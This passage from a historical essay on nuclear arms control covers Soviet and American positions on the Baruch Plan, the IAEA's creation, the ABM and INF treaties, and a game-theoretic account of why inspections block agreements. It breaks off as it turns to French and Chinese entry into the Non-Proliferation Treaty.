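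Inspection would also have exposed the country to attack. Soviet leaders kept the locations of their factories and bases secret to protect them from American bombers, and foreign inspectors would have learned those locations. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have solved this problem, because inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a mortal danger to Soviet leaders.

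Soviet officials also expected the United States to control the authority. Only Poland regularly voted with them. Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, thought an international control body would probably be American in practice. The veto was their main protection in such a body, and Baruch wanted to remove it.

These reasons fit the Soviet position, but there is less direct evidence of what Stalin thought. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which show that both men followed the talks closely. On 12 October 1946 Skobeltsyn warned Molotov and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the bomb programme, that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict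 international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved Molotov's proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

The cables do not show that either man thought an agreement was possible, or wanted one. Holloway infers that Stalin hoped to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly, and that a coherent alternative to the American plan served this purpose. He quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko was in a good position to judge, but this is his opinion, not a record of a decision. The Soviet position had hardly changed by November 1948, when a draft directive, included in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, dismissed production quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

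The United States was also a reluctant partner. It had brought most of its troops home and relied on the bomb to deter the larger Soviet army in Europe. In July 1946 Congress banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of that year the administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved them. Success would have required a much larger change, in their view, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of equal strength.

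Goldschmidt thinks an opportunity may have been lost. He does not believe that either country would have renounced the bomb by 1948, but he thinks negotiations based on the 1947 proposals might have led to an early treaty that left only two nuclear powers, each with a small arsenal. That possibility depends on whether the Soviet offer of inspection was sincere, which the majority never tested. The Commission reported a deadlock in May 1948. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, dates the final suspension of the talks to November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet test.

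### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 it was too late for the 1946 plan, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had weapons and large programmes to make material for more, and neither could be confident of finding what the other had hidden. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's founding Statute and then worked there for more than twenty years, reports in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that American policymakers and their allies had concluded it was pointless to keep discussing nuclear disarmament. He adds that there was also a commercial motive, as American companies were beginning to fear that British and Canadian competitors would take the market for civilian nuclear technology.

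On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a new agency to the UN General Assembly, in the speech that launched his "Atoms for Peace" policy. Governments with nuclear programmes would give the agency natural uranium and fissile material (the kinds of uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). The agency would store and distribute this material for electricity, medicine and agriculture. Eisenhower hoped that the contributions would gradually reduce the American and Soviet arsenals until neither country could defeat the other with a single attack. He stressed that the work could begin without the suspicions that any attempt at worldwide inspection would arouse.

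The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), a confidential draft for American officials, says that Moscow had been campaigning with considerable success for a ban on nuclear weapons, and that the speech also gave Washington a way to counter this.

### From refusal to membership

According to the same history, the Soviet government agreed in January 1954 to discuss the agency on condition that those meetings alternate with meetings about a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, sent an outline of the agency on 19 March. Molotov replied on 27 April, mostly ignoring the outline and insisting that governments renounce the use of nuclear weapons before discussing peaceful uses.

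Molotov also objected that the agency might increase the supply of weapons material by spreading reactors around the world, since reactors that generate electricity produce it as a by-product. Fischer quotes the American diplomat Gerard Smith, who remembered having to explain to Dulles that Molotov understood the science better than he did. The Americans could only answer that ways could be found to prevent such an increase.

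On 1 May the United States told Moscow that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation, and it repeated the point in July. That summer it began talks with Britain and Canada, then brought in France, Belgium and South Africa, and later Australia and Portugal. These eight states included every substantial uranium producer outside the Soviet bloc. Under their draft, the agency would exist once eight countries had ratified, including any three of the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union, so the Soviet Union could not stop it by staying away.

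In its next note, on 22 September, Moscow repeated its demand for a ban, but for the first time it also described the kind of agency it might accept. The agency should give no state a privileged position, should not harm any member's security, and should report to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Moscow also responded to the American remark about preventing the diversion of material by offering to study how this could be done. The next day Dulles told the General Assembly that the United States would not suspend its efforts while it waited for Moscow.

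On 29 November 1954 the Soviet government dropped its demand that talks on peaceful uses of atomic energy depend on a pledge not to use nuclear weapons, though it still wanted the pledge.

On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union said it was ready to negotiate on the agency and offered 50 kilograms of fissile material. It then seemed to prefer a clearing house that would arrange deals between governments without holding any material itself. In late August experts from six countries, including the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to discuss safeguards. These are the inspection and accounting measures that check that civilian nuclear material is not used for weapons. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who led the American delegation, reported that the Soviet experts showed no enthusiasm for inspection but did not deny that it could work.

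In a note of 1 October 1955, the Soviet Union accepted the eight-nation draft, with amendments, as a basis for the Statute. It now favoured an agency that would hold nuclear material itself and employ its own inspectors. American officials saw this as a radical change and guessed that the Geneva meeting had helped cause it. The Soviet Union also suggested a drafting conference. To keep the initiative, the United States sent its own invitations, adding the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to the original eight. The twelve governments drafted the Statute in Washington between 27 February and 18 April 1956. A conference in New York approved it that October, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957.

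### Which changes mattered

| | Baruch Plan, as developed by 1947 | Soviet proposals of 1947 | IAEA Statute of 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | National governments | National governments |
| What inspectors can visit | Any country, including searches for hidden activity | All nuclear facilities, at intervals | Projects with agency help, and whatever else governments submit |
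| Existing nuclear weapons | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed first | Not covered |
| Response to violations | Punishment without a veto | Recommendations to the Security Council | Limited sanctions by the agency, and a report to the Security Council |

Fischer points out that joining the IAEA legally obliged a state only to pay its share of the costs. Inspectors would visit countries that received nuclear help through the agency or asked for inspection. The Soviet Union expected to give such help, so it could join without opening any of its plants to inspectors. This avoided the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Zaidi and Dafoe think was so hard to resolve in the 1946 talks.

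The agency's less intrusive design was probably necessary for Soviet membership, but it does not explain the timing. Eisenhower had already set worldwide inspection aside in December 1953, and Molotov still refused the following April. The Soviet bomb does not explain the timing either. After the Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949, an agreement could no longer stop it from getting the bomb, but it made no move towards an agency for another five years.

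Stalin's death in March 1953 is a more plausible turning point. Fischer thinks this agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. But the Soviet government kept its precondition for another twenty months, and Molotov, who had worked out the 1946 position with Stalin, was foreign minister when the government dropped it.

The clearest change between April and November 1954 was that Washington decided to proceed without Moscow, using what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. The United States did not have this power in 1946. Goldschmidt recalls that the Americans never considered carrying out the Baruch Plan without the Soviet Union, because putting everyone else's plants under international management would have been pointless while a Soviet programme went on in secret. Unlike nuclear disarmament, an agency that trained scientists and helped countries obtain reactor fuel could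 work without the Soviet Union.

The United States was prepared to go ahead without the Soviet Union, but this would still have meant settling for a smaller agency, because there was little sense in placing American material in a common pool without Soviet contributions. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said in November 1954 that the agency might in that case do better to handle requests than to take custody of material.

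Exclusion from the agency would have done the Soviet Union little material harm, because it had its own uranium and reactors and by July 1955 was already helping other countries start nuclear programmes. But it had more to lose in influence. In *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016), Holloway finds that the Soviet government did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy around the world. It also expected the agency to bring political influence and scientific collaboration.

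Some independent evidence supports the scientific motive. In July 1954 a commission under Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, reported that the country had fallen seriously behind in parts of nuclear physics, and blamed this partly on the complete lack of contact with foreign scientists. In August 1955 some 1,500 delegates attended a United Nations conference in Geneva, the first scientific meeting abroad that Soviet scientists had attended since the war. Moscow had announced its decision to negotiate three weeks earlier, so the conference cannot have caused that decision, but it may have made the agency more attractive.

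The dates also fit another explanation, that Moscow dropped its precondition for the agency as part of a wider change in policy. In September and October 1954, during the General Assembly's debate on disarmament, Soviet diplomats indicated that a ban on using nuclear weapons no longer had to come before talks on controlling them. If the two changes were connected, the risk of exclusion may have mattered less than the sequence of events suggests. The American history cannot settle the question, since it records what Soviet notes contained and when they arrived. We would need internal Soviet papers from that autumn in which officials compared joining the agency with staying out.

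### Joining a rival's agency

From the Soviet point of view, the IAEA was close to being an organization led by rivals. An American president had proposed it, and American, British and Canadian officials had drafted most of its statute before the Soviet Union took part.

In its October 1955 note, the Soviet government asked that the agency report to the Security Council, where it had a veto. It also wanted permanent seats on the agency's board for the Council's permanent members, although it had insisted that no state should have a privileged position. It got much of what it asked for. The Statute requires the agency to report to the Council on questions of international security and reserves board seats for the five members most advanced in atomic technology, which everyone understood would include the Soviet Union. The agency's headquarters were placed in Vienna, in neutral Austria, on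 the border between the two blocs.

The Soviet Union lost on other points. It failed to require a three-quarters majority for the budget, and it could not get China's seat for the communist government in Beijing. The United States also insisted on an American, the former congressman Sterling Cole, as the first Director General, despite Soviet objections. Moscow joined anyway, and it appears to have cared more about a secure place on the board and the link to the Security Council than about who ran the staff.

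The Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA*, which summarises work by the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, describes American–Soviet understanding during the negotiations as strikingly good at times. It did not extend far into safeguards. When the American delegation proposed detailed inspection powers in Washington in 1956, India objected. It wanted to postpone the subject until the agency was running and to exempt natural uranium, which it planned to use in its own reactor. The Soviet Union gave India some support, although it had called for inspectors in a note a few months earlier.

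Moscow gave up little by supporting India, since inspectors would not come to the Soviet Union and the developing countries whose friendship it wanted disliked the American proposals. It also attached few conditions to its own nuclear aid. Recipients had to promise to use the aid peacefully and return the used fuel, but they did not have to accept inspectors. Requiring them to return the fuel was still a real precaution, because the fuel contained plutonium. Holloway concludes that the Soviet government saw the agency as a place to compete with the United States as well as to cooperate with it.

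The Soviet Union competed vigorously in the agency's first years. Ralph Bunche, a senior United Nations official, remarked that the Cold War raged more violently on the IAEA's board than in the United Nations. The board met 84 times between October 1957 and the end of June 1958, and it held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first safeguards staff. The Soviet delegate opposed even inviting an observer from Euratom, the Western European atomic energy community, arguing that Euratom was a military body.

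The United States also helped keep the agency weak. Many American legislators preferred to supply nuclear material directly to countries of their choice, and by the end of 1959 the United States had made cooperation agreements with 42 countries. In 1958 it also accepted Euratom's own inspections in place of the agency's. Fischer considers that decision a more serious setback than the failure of Eisenhower's bank.

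### The Soviet turn on safeguards

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began to see safeguards differently. France had tested a nuclear weapon in 1960, and several other industrial countries were learning how to make one. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and afterwards both looked for nuclear arms control measures that would serve them both. They agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. China's first test the next year added to the alarm about the spread of nuclear weapons. Fischer writes that preventing this spread had become a common cause, and that from 1963 cooperation between the two powers kept most Cold War quarrels out of the agency's meetings.

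The agency's original safeguards covered only particular plants or deliveries of fuel, so a country could put one reactor under inspection and build another without telling anyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 closed much of this gap by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's main sponsors.

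Fischer's account suggests that Soviet officials came to support inspection mostly because their interests had changed, rather than because a decade in the agency had persuaded them it was a good thing. In 1956 strict safeguards would have annoyed India and other possible friends, but by the mid-1960s lax ones might have helped new nuclear powers to emerge near Soviet borders. China was a warning, because the Soviet Union had given it nuclear help in the 1950s and had since quarrelled with it. West Germany was probably also a concern. Fischer cites a report in *Le Monde* that France seriously considered building nuclear weapons with West Germany and Italy after the Suez crisis of 1956.

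The treaty also did not oblige the Soviet Union to admit inspectors. If Soviet officials had come to believe in inspection as a principle, we might have expected them to offer their own civilian plants for inspection at the same time. Instead, like the United States, they supported a rule that applied to others. Experience in the agency may still have helped. Soviet and American diplomats had spent years working on the same board, and by the 1960s the agency had an inspectorate that both countries knew and could give a larger job. But this would better explain why they chose the IAEA to carry out inspections than why they wanted inspections.

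### The objection that the agency left the arms race alone

The main objection to calling this a reversal is that Moscow never accepted the controls it had rejected in 1946. The Baruch Plan was meant to eliminate national nuclear weapons, whereas the IAEA did not limit them. Fischer calls the agency essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race for nearly forty years after its creation. Dulles had presented this limitation as an advantage in September 1954, when he assured the General Assembly that the initial provisions of the plan for the agency would not affect Soviet military capability.

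The numbers support the objection. Eisenhower had wanted the agency to draw material out of the arsenals, but the United States promised 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Only tiny amounts of this ever went to Vienna. Fischer reports that between 1952 and 1960 the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700 and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700.

The IAEA covered only part of what the 1946 plan proposed. It dealt with the danger that civilian nuclear technology would help more countries build bombs, and left existing bombs to other negotiations. Soviet membership is therefore good evidence that a great power will join a rival's institution when membership requires few concessions and exclusion is politically awkward, but not that the Soviet Union would have let the agency restrict its weapons.

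The agency later did more than its founders expected. At the 1956 conference on the agency's Statute, Thailand, probably with American encouragement, proposed letting any state ask for safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering for inspection. Twelve years later the clause gave the agency a legal basis for inspecting members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A stronger Statute might have kept the Soviet Union out in 1957, and the United States and the Soviet Union might then have had no agency acceptable to both when they wanted one.

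The objection also leaves out how far the United States had moved. In 1948 the American-led majority on the Commission had rejected periodic inspection of nationally owned plants as hopelessly inadequate. The IAEA relied on that method, and its inspectors had access to fewer places than the Soviet proposals of 1947 would have allowed. The Soviet Union had dropped its demand that a ban on nuclear weapons come first, but the United States had also given up international ownership and accepted a version of the Soviet approach to inspection. Goldschmidt found it curious that Soviet diplomats never pointed this out.

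## Why did Soviet leaders come to accept arms limits and inspectors?

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union supported inspection of other countries' nuclear plants, but it let no inspectors into its own bases and had accepted no limit on the number of its missiles. In 1972 it signed a treaty with the United States that restricted missile defences, and in 1986 and 1987 it agreed to let foreign inspectors watch its army and visit its missile sites. These reversals had different causes. By the end of the negotiations over inspectors, the US government was at least as nervous about them as the Soviet government was.

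### Missile defence at Glassboro

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. Soviet engineers first shot down a ballistic missile in 1961 and soon began building a defence around Moscow. Timerbaev (2023), then a young official in the Soviet foreign ministry, recalls that the leadership considered defence good and offence evil.

From January 1964, American officials began to suggest that both countries give up missile defence systems. Timerbaev's superior, Kirill Novikov, asked him to collect these suggestions, some of which had come through scientists. Novikov thought that no system could protect the whole country, and that trying to build one would provoke the Americans into adding missiles. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to ask the Party leadership for a review. Aleksandr Shchukin, a scientist who had helped shape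 the ABM programme, then summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him sarcastically how anyone could forbid defence.

On 18 March 1966 Moscow told its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, to sound out the Americans about limiting defences and offensive missiles together. The American official he met was unenthusiastic about the package.

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Benjamin Read of the State Department summarised their exchanges in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Kosygin said the underlying problem was offensive weapons, not defences. Over lunch Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, urged him to accept limits on both. Kosygin replied that he would agree if the Americans considered the whole arms race, but he did not seem to believe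 they would. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones.

Two days later Johnson repeatedly asked for a time and place for talks. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin answered that any discussion of cutting military budgets would be academic while the Vietnam War continued. He had rejected a limit on defences alone, and he also avoided setting a date for wider talks. In August Dobrynin told the American ambassador in Moscow that diplomats struggled to win this argument at home because their opponents raised technical points the diplomats could not answer.

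### How a defence can bring more missiles

In 1964, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that missile defences would not stop a determined opponent and would start a race between offence and defence (von Hippel 1989, *Arms Control Physics*).

Suppose a country thinks it can deter an attack if 200 of its warheads would reach their targets, and it has 200. Its rival then builds a defence. If the defence will stop half the warheads, the country needs 400. But nobody can test a defence against a real attack, so cautious planners assume it will stop three-quarters, and they build 800. If it then stops only half, 400 warheads get through, twice as many as before the rival built the defence. The problem is worse because, as McNamara pointed out, the attacker can add warheads more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors.

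A weak defence can also make a crisis more dangerous. It could not stop a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles that an enemy had left after being hit first. Each government would then have more reason to fear a surprise attack and to strike first. A country may therefore be safer if it leaves its own cities undefended. Many American officers found this conclusion as odd as Shchukin did.

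### Why Moscow agreed to limit defences

On 21 June 1968 Kosygin wrote to Johnson that he hoped for an exchange of views "before long" (State Department, *Editorial Note*). The two governments announced talks on 1 July, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed them until late 1969. Negotiators took another year and a half to agree, in May 1971, to concentrate on a permanent treaty on missile defences and add some restrictions on offensive weapons (Nazarkin 2021).

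In May 1972, both governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country to defend two areas with at most 100 interceptors at each. They also signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Kosygin had insisted on treating offence and defence together, and the negotiators formally did so. But only the limits on defences were permanent, so Moscow had settled for less than he had asked for at Glassboro. It had also dropped his objection about Vietnam, where American forces were still fighting.

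The change in the balance of forces fits these dates well. In 1967 the United States had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, so a limit on defences would have left the Soviets outnumbered and unprotected. By 1972 the Soviets had roughly caught up.

The Soviet Union's prospects without a treaty had also become worse, because it would now have to compete with a richer country that had better technology. Johnson told Kosygin at Glassboro that he was holding back a full American ABM system to give talks a chance. Three months later, his administration announced a lighter system, Sentinel. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) lists several Soviet motives, including the American lead, the arrival of missiles with several warheads, and a wish to make equality with the United States official.

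Cost mattered too, but it explains the timing less well, because Kosygin was already complaining at Glassboro that Soviet agencies were making conflicting demands on his budget. By 1972, though, the probable cost of a race in defences had changed.

Checking compliance had also become easier. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares the 1972 limits with a 1964 American proposal to freeze both countries' missiles, bombers and defences. The 1964 proposal required inspectors, whom Moscow refused to admit. In 1972 each government relied on its own satellites, which could reliably photograph launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. This is good evidence that satellites shaped the agreement. However, American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so later improvements in satellites must have made the difference.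 The 1964 freeze also had another drawback for Moscow, since it would have made Soviet inferiority in numbers permanent.

Adler puts more weight on ideas. He argues that American experts developed a theory of arms control, convinced their own government, and passed it on to the Soviet Union. Much of the contact took place at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had met since 1957. Von Hippel credits two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade the Soviet government.

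In a 1972 report quoted by Evangelista (2023) in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Millionshchikov traced six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, to Pugwash proposals. But he was a leading member of Pugwash. Timerbaev's memoir is more independent evidence. It shows that the scientists' messages reached the foreign ministry before the sounding of March 1966. It also shows that some officials were already convinced, and that Shchukin, a distinguished scientist, was not.

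The scientists probably help to explain why Moscow had a proposal ready in 1966, but they explain the next six years less well, because their argument did not change in that time. Leaders could also sign the treaty without believing that argument. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that President Richard Nixon's administration pursued the treaty for several purposes at once, including military advantage.

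### Open Skies and the test ban

Satellites allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile launchers without letting inspectors into either country. Other weapons were harder to see from above, and for thirty years Soviet leaders refused the inspections that might have revealed them.

At Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The Soviet government rejected this "Open Skies" proposal, saying the flights would be used for spying. Soviet leaders had the same worry about inspectors in 1946, when they feared that inspectors would reveal targets for American bombers.

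Moscow objected to inspectors in some places but accepted them in Antarctica, under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, because it had no military secrets there. In a disarmament proposal to the United Nations that year, it acknowledged that inspection was necessary but warned that, before disarmament was complete, inspectors might learn things that would harm a country's security.

The talks on banning nuclear tests came closer to agreement. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three inspections a year, and the Americans had lowered their demand to seven.

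Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have guaranteed that cheating was caught. Suppose there are 100 suspicious tremors in a year and five are secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would find at least one test about 14 per cent of the time with three visits and about 31 per cent of the time with seven. Choosing the most suspicious sites would improve those odds, but a few visits could still only deter cheating. Soviet officials saw each extra visit as another opportunity for espionage. The two sides could not agree, and the treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

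### How much an inspector may see

Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals would race to build arms when they could keep the same balance of power at lower cost if both held back. The usual explanation, that each fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete because a government can show that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can prevent arms agreements because inspectors would see too much. Under what they call the transparency requirement, inspectors must have enough access to expose cheating. Under the security requirement, inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would do better to attack, or to build weapons that exploit what it has learned, than to keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

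In their model, state B might arm and state A wants to stop it. A rewards B for holding back. An attempt to arm costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. A stops the reward if it detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, because B cannot hide a finished weapon. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, B keeps the agreement if

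(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *S* is the largest reward A can offer, and *G* is how much better off B is with the new weapon than if it is caught. The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

For example, let *S* be 10, *G* be 40, *k* be 2 and *λ* be 0.2. B expects to gain 6 by cheating, so the agreement holds only if *τ* is at least 0.5. If A's spies and satellites can reach 0.5 by themselves, B can sign without admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, and the 1972 agreements are an example. If spies and satellites would catch only 30 per cent of failed attempts, B must admit inspectors, and the deal is an open one.

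Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 20 to A, while exploiting what its inspectors have seen would be worth 30*τ*. A can be trusted if *τ* is below two-thirds, so any level of access between 0.5 and two-thirds will work. If B has more secrets near the inspected sites, exploiting them might be worth 50*τ*. A would then break the agreement at any *τ* above 0.4, so B would not allow more access than that. Because an agreement needs at least 0.5, none is possible.

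In the model, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed only cheating. Agreements fail because inspections would also expose other secrets kept in the same places. A ban on producing nuclear material is easier to check than a ban on assembling bombs, because reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, while a small team could assemble a bomb at any of many military bases.

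Coe and Vaynman also test this on cases outside the Cold War. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed how few supplies its forces had. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors' visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow Saddam. Iraq had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996, but it never allowed inspectors enough access to prove this.

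### Gorbachev and the marshals

Soviet leaders reversed their position on inspection soon after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Thirty-five states were then negotiating in Stockholm on ways to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely, and Western governments wanted the right to inspect military exercises.

Coe and Vaynman describe an August 1986 meeting of the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, in the online appendix to their article. Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator at Stockholm, argued that inspections would also let the Soviet Union learn about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him and sent him to discuss inspections with the Americans.

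Under the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, governments had to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops. A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection on the ground or from the air, and the other state could refuse only if it had already accepted three that year. This was the first time the Soviet Union had agreed to compulsory inspection of military activity on its own territory.

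Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had come to believe that the armed forces were hiding their own failings more than the country's secrets. Shevardnadze later wrote that opposition to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspectors might even help Gorbachev learn more about what his generals and arms factories were doing.

Scientists also contributed to this reversal. In 1986 American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site in a joint project with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Evangelista counts the acceptance of intrusive inspections among the successes, or partial successes, of such contacts. Soviet physicists also studied the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a new missile defence. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US Scientists Helped End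 the Cold War Nuclear Arms Race*, they advised against copying it and recommended cheaper countermeasures. This advice probably made it easier for Gorbachev to decide, in February 1987, to sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles without first getting limits on Reagan's plan.

### Washington's retreat from "anytime, anywhere"

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The banned missiles included the Soviet SS-20, which threatened much of Europe, and the American Pershing 2, which could hit Moscow with very little warning. Satellites could not reliably count these missiles because their mobile launchers could move at night.

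In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States had asked for "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any site connected with missiles. The request committed it to nothing unless the Soviet Union agreed. During the Cold War, American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they were confident Moscow would refuse and look worse for it.

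In April 1987 Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive checks. His negotiator Yuli Vorontsov pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors to stop at the factory gates, while he would let them in. Some of this may have been bluff, but internal Soviet papers from 1986 show that officials were seriously considering inspections of missile plants.

American officials now had to consider that Soviet inspectors in US factories might learn about stealth aircraft, advanced radar and manufacturing methods. Under the original terms, an inspector could have demanded to visit even a breakfast cereal plant, so officials nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection. General William Burns, the head of the US arms control agency, told Congress in 1988 that inspection anywhere and at any time would have put national security at unnecessary risk.

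The negotiators settled on visits to listed sites, some at short notice, and permanent monitoring outside one factory in each country. The Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with an identical first stage, so inspectors had to tell the two apart. Because opening every canister would have revealed the SS-25's secrets, American engineers built an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, and showed little else. Soviet officials still complained later that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

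This history suggests that a government that refuses inspection can later agree to it without a less intrusive method. The Politburo accepted inspectors before the scanner was ready, and Soviet negotiators then offered more access than Washington wanted. Soviet leaders had changed their estimate of what they had to hide. The United States, however, needed a narrower method once it took seriously the prospect of being inspected itself.

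### How far the evidence reaches

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the American retreat very well. When the officials who had demanded broad access faced the same access to their own factories, their reasons for refusing it were the ones the theory predicts.

Coe and Vaynman are less convincing on Gorbachev. They say that the Soviet leadership reassessed the danger from inspection and found it mild. But Akhromeyev feared that inspectors would see weak forces, as the British Admiralty had feared in 1932. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a serious security risk in the British case and mostly as bureaucratic embarrassment in the Soviet one. They argue that exposing Britain's weakness could have cost it the confidence of France, but they also knew whether each government had signed, which may have influenced their judgment. A fairer test would estimate the danger before looking at the result. Gorbachev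 may also have cared less than his predecessors about a danger that had not changed.

The three arms races they study are important cases, accounting for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But we can't tell from that figure how much of the spending better inspection methods would have prevented, because rivals may not want an agreement in the first place. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that governments today must be willing to negotiate before they can work out how to check an agreement.

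### Why agreements between two countries were easier

Only the United States and the Soviet Union had large missile forces and ABM programmes, so an agreement between them could achieve most of its purpose without other countries. Each could also admit inspectors in return for access to the other's sites. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. Negotiators could design a scanner for two particular missiles at one plant, whereas a universal treaty needs rules that protect every member's secrets.

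The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly and discussed complaints in joint commissions where neither could outvote the other, so neither had to join a body that its rival led. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could in principle protect secrets by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq's experience shows why they might not.

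In *What History Can Teach*, the historian James Cameron (2020) argues that the two governments used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics.

Wider agreements such as Stockholm were possible, but Stockholm covered military exercises and did not reduce anyone's forces. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with an enormous secret programme. Even after discovering the programme, the United States opposed stronger checks in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence research.

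The two-party agreements left a great deal uncovered. The 1972 limits on launchers did not restrict how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries soon fitted many more. Under the INF Treaty, they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, but the treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, and each government could keep the nuclear material from the warheads. The treaty also did not bind other countries. China went on to build many missiles of the banned ranges, one of the reasons the United States gave for leaving the treaty in 2019.

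## What brought holdouts into the nuclear, ozone and climate treaties?

France and China both had nuclear weapons but were not bound by the agreements between Washington and Moscow. Both had also refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but they joined in 1992 without any change to its text. China and India joined the ozone treaty only after its members set up a fund to help them comply. The United States accepted a climate agreement with emission targets only after negotiators let each country choose its own targets.

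### French and Chinese objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep its weapons if it promises not to help others get them and to negotiate on disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspection in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology. France and China had both tested weapons before the cut-off date, so they could join and keep their weapons.

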